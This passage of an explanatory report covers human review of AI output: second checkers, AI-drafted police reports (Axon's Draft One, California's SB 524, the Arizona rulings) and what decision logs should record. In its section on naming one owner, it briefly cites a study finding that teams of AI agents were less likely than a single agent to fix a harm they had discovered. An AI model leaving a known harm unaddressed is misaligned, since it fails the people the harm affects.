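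This cut the time changes spent in review, including the wait for a reviewer, by 11.6%. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so they do not seem to have rushed. One developer worried that the new assignments would delay other work, but changes that already had a named reviewer showed no significant slowdown.

The trial measured speed, not how many errors reviewers caught. Viewing time didn't change, but that is only weak evidence that the reviews were equally good, especially given the circuit-board result. The problem also differed from that of two inspectors, because only one person at Meta had to approve a change. Naming that person made it clear who should start, but the trial can't show how carefully two reviewers would work if both had to approve it.

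### Recent studies with AI

Most recent research on combining people with AI is about which rule gives the most accurate answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a form of second reading in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. If each of the three were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, this rule would give the right answer in 89.6% of cases. The first person and the AI would both be wrong in 4% of cases, which the second person would never see.

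The researchers compared this rule with the more common arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The tiebreaker rule was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer 34% of the time.

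When the AI was wrong, however, the tiebreaker rule was about 12 points less accurate than AI advice. Tiebreakers rejected a wrong AI answer in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who had seen the advice and could keep their first answer. The rule was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A workflow meant mainly to catch the AI's mistakes could therefore miss more of them under this rule, even with higher average accuracy. The rule also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

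*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) explains when a machine is a better partner than another person. People tend to agree with each other more than with a machine, partly because they rely on similar information. A machine that makes different mistakes can therefore add more than an equally accurate colleague. This advantage shrinks as the machine's answers become more like people's.

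Neither analysis can show whether people loaf, because the researchers paired judgements that people had already made separately. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* also used existing labels to simulate double reading of eye photographs. In a workplace, the first reader would know that a machine was checking the same case and that a colleague might be called in.

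Studies of groups working with AI offer only partial answers. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, teams of mostly four to six workers used an algorithm's advice. The advice seemed to help larger teams more, but the difference could have been due to chance. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people discussed a task with a generative AI. People in one of the two roles reported less loafing when the AI had a more prominent place in the discussion, while those in the other role reported no difference. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams received answers from two AIs. Teams changed their answers more readily when the AIs agreed, which usually improved their accuracy but could amplify an error both AIs had made.

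*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that after a moral failure, participants paired with an AI rated their own responsibility higher than those paired with a person (47.8 against 40.8 on average). Those paired with an AI may have thought that it could not share the blame. But the circuit-board experiment suggests that feeling responsible does not guarantee that people check the work well.

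### Hiding the first result

The strongest evidence for hiding the first checker's result from the second comes from the chemical-quality experiments, where second inspectors cut their effort only when they could see it. In the mammogram experiments, hiding it made little difference. Pairs found 70% of the targets in the last block when it was hidden and 67% when it was visible. A Dutch breast screening study that Cymek cites found slightly better detection with hidden results but also slightly more false alarms. Hiding the first result therefore seems most useful where reviewers are busy with other work and a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

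It also works only if the checkers have no other source of shared errors. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, forecasters who saw their teammates' answers were wrong together 15% more often than forecasters from different teams, though people may not have joined teams at random. Forecasters who had only received the same training showed no such increase. AI can connect checkers less visibly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a new form of social influence, an AI that many people consult privately. If two reviewers ask the same chatbot before giving their separate opinions, both may repeat its mistake.

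The order of work can prevent this. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a review of research on a psychological therapy, two people independently finished extracting data from the studies before looking at an AI's cross-check.

Training with AI may still leave people with similar blind spots. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help during training became more accurate, but their errors overlapped more than those of novices who had it only while diagnosing. If two readers had the same AI-based training, a hospital may therefore gain less from adding the second than their individual scores suggest.

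### Naming one owner

Meta's trial supports naming one person when the risk is that nobody starts. Naming one person would also have addressed the confusion in *Lacey* over who was checking the citations. Something similar may work for AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of agents were less likely than a single agent to fix a harm they had discovered. Making one agent the safety lead restored the single agent's pattern of behaviour, but giving the team a safety document did not. These results come from AI agents, so they are weak evidence about people.

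Making one person responsible for a check does not give her more time to do it, and it can draw attention to the wrong behaviour. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers received advice from an AI that was more accurate than any of them, but they gained less from it when their reliance on it was visible. A manager assessing a reviewer's contribution should look at the errors she caught and missed rather than how often she agreed with the AI.

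### Planting known errors

Airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, partly because real ones are rare. Cymek suggests fake targets as one way to improve detection, though her experiments did not test them. A company could likewise plant errors in AI output, provided that before the work goes out it removes any the reviewers missed.

Measuring what a second checker adds would take many planted errors. If an organisation plants 100 and the first checker catches 80, the second checker's record on the remaining 20 matters most. Catching six of those would suggest a catch rate of 30%, but with so few errors the true rate could easily be from about 10% to 50%. Narrowing that range to about 20% to 40% would take some 400 planted errors. The results would be too optimistic if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, so it would be best to copy mistakes that reviewers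 have missed before.

### Giving each checker a different task

People loaf less when their contribution is unique, according to research that Cymek cites. Giving checkers different tasks can also make them less likely to miss the same errors. Some programmers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues first have an AI check a code change for common mistakes, then concentrate on design and risk themselves.

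The drawback of splitting the work is that each error may get only one check. In the example at the start, two people doing the same check caught 86% of errors. If they divide the work with no overlap, each has to catch more than 86% of the errors in her own half to do better. That may be realistic if each has twice as long per error or knows her half particularly well. If it isn't, they could divide the routine checks and both separately check the few items that would do the most harm if wrong.

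## AI-drafted police reports and the record of who decided what

When an AI drafts a document and a person edits it, an organisation can find out what the person contributed only if it keeps the original draft. In April 2024, Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, released Draft One, a program that drafts police reports. It originally discarded each draft as soon as the officer had finished with it. Police reports help determine whether someone stays in jail and what charges they face, so courts have begun to ask which parts the software wrote.

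### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. He selects the recordings, enters the type of incident and the severity of the charge, and chooses a length of up to about 800 words. The program suggests details to add, which he can type or dictate. It then writes the narrative in the first person, as if the officer were speaking.

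Draft One works from the words on the recording and does not analyse the video. A knife that nobody mentions aloud will be missing from the draft unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe what they see while they are recording. The program inserts a bracketed placeholder where it lacks information, and the officer can't submit the report without dealing with it.

After editing, the officer signs a statement by typing his name under it. In the default wording, he confirms that he has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches his recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy. He can copy up to half of the draft in short pieces before the program prompts him to sign.

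Departments can switch on further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer with a 400-word draft could meet a 10% requirement by moving one 40-word passage. Mother Jones' *Government documents show police disabling AI oversight tools* (2025) reports, based on records obtained by journalists, that departments almost uniformly turned such features off. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, also turned off a notice on each report saying that AI had helped write it.

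The main selling point of AI-drafted reports is less paperwork, but the evidence for this is mixed. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* cites a randomised trial with 85 officers and 755 reports, in which AI assistance did not significantly reduce writing time. That could be a good sign if the officers spent the time checking the draft, but we can't tell from the total time whether they did.

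### Axon's missing first draft

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported, based on police records and Axon's manuals, that Draft One saved neither the first draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into his report, and the draft disappeared when he closed the window. Axon's logs showed that he had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which sentences the AI had written.

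An Axon product manager told a panel that the company chose not to store the original draft because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors have to give the defence evidence that favours the defendant, and a draft that differs from the final report might qualify.

Axon said publicly that Draft One follows departments' existing practice of saving only the final, approved report. A spokesperson told Ars Technica that officers remain fully responsible for the report's content (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). Axon's product page compares the program to the phone lines that some officers use to dictate reports before signing them. Another Axon employee pointed out that nobody makes an officer save every version of a report typed in a word processor.

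Comparing Draft One to a word processor is weak, as EFF argues, because Axon's software, not the officer, writes the first version of the report. Axon is right that the signature makes the officer answerable for the whole report. But courts also use a report as evidence of what the officer saw and remembered, so it matters whether the officer wrote a sentence or only left it in.

When defence lawyers cross-examine an officer in court, they often point out contradictions between his testimony and his report. EFF warns that an officer caught in a lie could blame the AI for the contradictory sentence, and nobody could easily disprove it. An honest officer who overlooked a sentence the AI invented couldn't prove that the AI wrote it.

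Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police chiefs in 2026 that "the software does not testify." He considers the risk greatest in use-of-force cases, which depend heavily on what the officer perceived. He expects officers to check their first few drafts carefully and then relax after dozens of accurate ones. An officer who signs an invented fact may also damage his credibility in later cases, and some prosecutors may stop calling him as a witness.

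### What California requires

California was one of the first states to regulate these reports. Its law, SB 524, took effect on 1 January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text. Its four main requirements answer different questions:

| Requirement | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The report names every AI program used and states that AI wrote all or part of it | That the officer used AI | How much of the text the AI wrote |
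| The officer signs to verify that he reviewed the report and that its facts are correct | Who answers for the report | How carefully he checked it |
| The agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as the report | What changed between the draft and the report | Why it changed |
| The agency keeps an audit trail for the same period, naming the user and any footage used | Who requested the draft, and from which recordings | What else the officer told the program |

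The law also states that a draft is not an officer's statement. This should protect an officer who corrects a mistake by the AI, because a defence lawyer can't present the uncorrected draft as the officer's earlier account. The lawyer can still compare the two versions and ask about the differences.

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and lawmakers narrowed the audit trail before passing it, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A police union group told the public radio station KVPR (2025) that the original bill would have burdened short-staffed forces by making them keep every draft. The compromise seems reasonable because the first draft and the final report together show the net effect of the officer's edits, and the versions in between would rarely add much.

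Axon responded with a setting, planned for release in December 2025, that keeps the original draft. The setting is off by default, so a department outside California may still keep no drafts. Departments can also choose to delete each draft along with the footage behind it. A Californian department that keeps reports longer than footage would break the law by using this option, and Axon advises such departments against it.

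Even a saved first draft doesn't always show whether the officer or the AI introduced a false statement. Suppose a report states that a man "made a threatening gesture", but the video shows nothing of the kind. If the phrase is missing from the first draft, the officer added it while editing. If the phrase is in the draft, someone may have said it on the recording, which a court can check. If no one did, either the AI invented it or the officer supplied it when the program asked for extra details. Axon logs that the officer gave extra details but does not store what he typed or dictated, so a court can't tell from the record whether the phrase was a software error or a false statement by the officer. Storing what he entered would let a court tell which it was.

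### Other states and an Arizona commissioner

Utah also requires police reports to disclose the use of generative AI and the author to certify that they checked the text for accuracy. In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reported that "at least two states", California and Utah, had laws on AI-written police reports.

Some prosecutors have gone further than legislators. The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, has refused AI-assisted narratives since September 2024. Connecticut's prosecutors imposed a moratorium on AI programs that write criminal reports, as their chief confirmed in 2026. A police department could therefore buy a program and find that its prosecutor won't accept the reports it drafts. These bans also avoid the question of who wrote what, if officers obey them.

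Two decisions in Maricopa County, Arizona, in November 2026 showed how little a court can learn from a bare disclosure of AI use. In one, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel had to decide whether police had probable cause, meaning enough evidence to justify an arrest. He released a man suspected of drunk driving because the state trooper's report disclosed help from an AI program called Truleo, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The trooper had stated that all the facts came from his own account, but he did not include that account. Fenzel wrote that he could not tell whether the trooper or the AI had written the allegations.

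Police in Gilbert used Draft One for the second report. Fenzel rejected an aggravated assault charge mainly because the report did not describe a threat of imminent injury. He accepted the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because the officer had not explained how much the AI had contributed. Gilbert police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns, so these decisions may reflect one person's view.

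The county's prosecutors had already sent police a sample disclosure in which the officer states that he used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organisation. That may be accurate if the officer wrote his own account and a program tidied it up, but it would be hard to defend for Draft One, which writes the whole first version from a transcript. An officer who used this statement with Draft One would be adding a doubtful claim about the AI to a report whose reliability is already in question. Attaching the first draft would have answered Fenzel's question better than any disclosure statement.

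### What a decision record should contain

Other workflows have the same problem. A decision record is the stored account of what the AI recommended, what the person saw and decided, when, and why. A series of such records forms an audit trail. To settle a dispute years later, an organisation would need roughly the following:

| What to keep | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The AI's version, settings and output | Whether the AI was wrong at the time |
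| What the person saw | Whether the warning or the underlying file reached them |
| Their judgement before seeing the AI's result | Whether the AI changed their mind |
| The final decision | Whether they followed the AI or overrode it |
| Their reasons | Whether the decision was reasonable given what they knew |
| The time of each step | Whether they had time to check, and whether they gave their reasons before anyone knew the outcome |
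| Their authority | Whether they could refuse, and who set the rules they worked under |

The record has to include the AI's output because it may be impossible to reproduce. A company may replace the model, and a generative program can write a different text from the same recording the second time. The record also has to show separately what the person saw, because software often calculates more than it displays. In the German breast screening study PRAIM, for example, the program ran in the background and rated scans that nobody had asked it to assess.

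Organisations are most likely to lack a record of the person's judgement before seeing the AI's output, because making one requires the person to commit to a view first. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) describes a good way to rely on AI in which the clinician forms her own hypotheses first, treats the AI's output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as a concept and has not tested whether it improves outcomes. Recording the clinician's first answer would still clearly help show whether the AI misled her. It probably did if her first answer was right and her final answer was wrong, but not if both were wrong.

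The record also has to be made when the decision is made. Sánchez kept no log of the papers he screened for the review, so he left out the usual counts because nobody could audit figures reconstructed afterwards. A reason written after a patient has come to harm cannot be audited either, even if it is sincere.

### Two records of one override

In an invented case, an AI marks a possible bleed on a patient's CT scan at night. The radiologist decides that there is no bleed, and the patient receives a drug that dissolves clots. The hospital's record might consist of one line:

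> 14 March. AI result: abnormal. Radiologist's result: normal. AI overridden.

Or it might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | On-call radiologist reads the scan with the AI result hidden. Finding: no bleed; calcium deposit on the left side. |
| 02:15 | Program version 4.1 displays "possible bleed" and marks the same spot. It shows no probability. |
| 02:16 | Radiologist opens the patient's scan from 2023. |
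| 02:18 | Final decision: no bleed. Reason: "Same deposit in 2023, same size." |
| 02:18 | Authority: on-call radiologist may overrule the AI alone. A second radiologist is available by phone; no call made. |

If the patient is then harmed, the first record hurts the radiologist's defense. It proves that she rejected a warning, which mock jurors have punished, and omits everything that might justify her decision. It also does little to help the patient, because it can't show whether the radiologist was careless.

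With the second record, another radiologist can check the 2023 scan. If the deposit is there, the override was probably reasonable, even if she also missed a small bleed. If the old scan shows nothing at that spot, her stated reason was false, and the record becomes strong evidence against her. The patient's lawyer would also ask why she didn't phone her colleague. Nobody can know in advance whether a good record will help or hurt the reviewer. That depends on what she actually did, which is a reason to keep the record.

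The second record need not take much longer to produce, because the software can store the times, the version and the display automatically. The radiologist has to enter only her first finding, her final decision and a one-line reason.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, but it focuses on what the machine did. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and monitor its operation. Article 12 does not generally require the logs to include the reviewer's judgement or reasons.

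The article sets more detailed rules for remote biometric identification, such as a face recognition search. The logs must record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. They would therefore identify the two people required by the Act's two-person rule. The article does not require the logs to record each person's answer separately, so they need not show whether the second person checked independently.

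Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other rules for high-risk systems.

Six months is short for a dispute. An outside reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for Nick van Terheyden's blood test seven months after the test, and malpractice claims can take years. "Appropriate" could be read as "for as long as someone can still challenge the decision", which would solve much of the problem. But a deployer that wants to save money or avoid awkward evidence will probably prefer the minimum.

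The Act may not apply to a European equivalent of Draft One. Its list of high-risk police uses includes systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence, but not programs that only draft a report. California's shorter law would then be more useful to a defendant, because it requires police to keep the AI's actual text.

### How keeping a record changes the decision

People may decide differently if they know that a record will show whether they disagreed with the AI. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes a small pilot study in which radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

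They read the X-rays first without AI. In the other three sessions, they received results from what they believed were real AI programs, but a researcher had chosen the results beforehand and made 12 of them wrong. In one session, the radiologists heard that the AI's results would be deleted. In the other two, they heard that the results would be kept, and in one of these a box marked any area that the AI called suspicious. The table shows how often they made a mistake on the 12 cases where the AI was wrong:

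| Session | Needless follow-up when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality | Missed cancer when the AI wrongly reported a normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Wrong AI results misled the radiologists in every session, and somewhat more when they thought the results would stay on file. The difference between keeping and deleting the results was statistically significant for needless follow-ups (*p* = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (*p* = 0.13). The researchers suggest that agreeing with the AI feels safer when a disagreement would be on record, which would be defensive deference.

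The evidence is thin because the analysis covered only five radiologists from one site, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had not fully believed the cover story. Five readers each judging eight cases with a false alarm make 40 judgements per session, so a difference of 5.5 percentage points is about two judgements. The much larger increase from the session without AI to the other sessions suggests that the AI's answer mattered far more than the filing rule. But nobody in the study could be sued, and a real threat of a lawsuit might have strengthened the record's effect.

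The group's later mock trials tested jurors rather than radiologists, so they don't replicate this study. A hospital should want a larger replication, with radiologists from several sites, before basing a policy on the result.

Deleting the AI's output would be a poor remedy even if the effect is real, because the patient would lose evidence and the hospital would lose the chance to learn from its errors. Making agreement and disagreement equally visible would be better. If staff have to explain themselves only when they depart from the AI, or need a supervisor's approval to do so as in Allegheny County, agreeing is easier. A hospital could also ask for a reason in a random sample of agreements. Storing the radiologist's first reading would help too, since there would then be a record when a radiologist drops a correct finding to match the AI.

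### What a log can't prove

A log entry proves only that someone clicked a button or typed a name. Draft One's log can include the full text of the statement the officer signed, but it doesn't show whether the officer read the draft. The time spent on a review is conclusive only when it is too short for a proper one, as with Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial.

Ye (2026) argues more broadly in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a trace can show where a judgement came from, but not whether the person has adopted it. Ye's example is a scientist who reviews a colleague's paper and submits a criticism that an AI wrote. This is acceptable only if the reviewer has assessed the criticism and can defend it, but the log would be the same either way. Ye proposes deciding in advance which judgements a named person must be able to explain, endorse and correct.

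A police department could apply this without collecting more data. A supervisor could pick a few reports each month and ask the officer to describe the incident without the text in front of him, then compare his account with the report and the video. This could reveal problems that no log would show, such as an officer who can't explain why his report calls someone "aggressive." The test is imperfect, because people also forget details they reported honestly, but it resembles the questioning a defence lawyer will do later, when more is at stake.

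Logging can also push people to hide their use of AI. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often kept quiet about using AI because colleagues might take it for laziness. Such workers have a reason to choose private tools that their employer doesn't log. Fenzel's decisions in Arizona create a similar incentive. A suspect was released after the trooper disclosed his use of AI. If he had pasted his notes into a chatbot and said nothing, he might have had no trouble. In litigation over immigration enforcement in Chicago, a federal judge questioned agents' credibility after evidence emerged that at least one had used ChatGPT to help prepare a use-of-force report. A department's audit trail is unlikely to include a program that the department didn't supply.

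Courts should still take undisclosed or poorly explained AI use into account, but hiding it has to carry clearly worse consequences than admitting it. For instance, a court could let an officer who disclosed using AI submit his original notes and the first draft before it decides how much weight to give the report.

### When someone else holds the evidence

The organisation that has to explain a decision may depend on its software vendor for the records it needs. In August 2024 a journalist asked the police in Frederick, Colorado, for reports written with Draft One, and the department struggled to find them. A representative of Axon, the vendor, first replied that there was no filter for such reports. Axon then said that it tracked them internally, and it exported the data.

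Whether a department could find its AI-drafted reports depended on its earlier choices. Lafayette, which had turned off the notice on its reports, told EFF that it could not produce a list of those written with AI. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a notice at the end of each report. It searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Axon's 2026 guide describes a department-wide usage report, which should make such requests easier to answer.

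The EU Court of Justice case on the credit agency SCHUFA had the same structure, since the lender that refused the loan did not know how the agency had calculated the score. This can continue under the AI Act, because providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs under their own control. A deployer that uses a program on the provider's servers may therefore have to ask the provider for evidence after a complaint arrives. By then the provider may have deleted it, or may see the request as the first step towards a lawsuit.

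SB 524 avoids part of this problem by making the police agency responsible for keeping the draft, whoever built the software. Elsewhere, the contract with the vendor has to ensure that drafts are kept. Atstupenas advises chiefs to ask before they buy whether the system preserves original drafts, whether the vendor can stop deletions when a lawsuit begins, and whether the department can export usable records years later. A department that already has such a program could test it by trying to reconstruct how the officer and the software wrote a report from last year.
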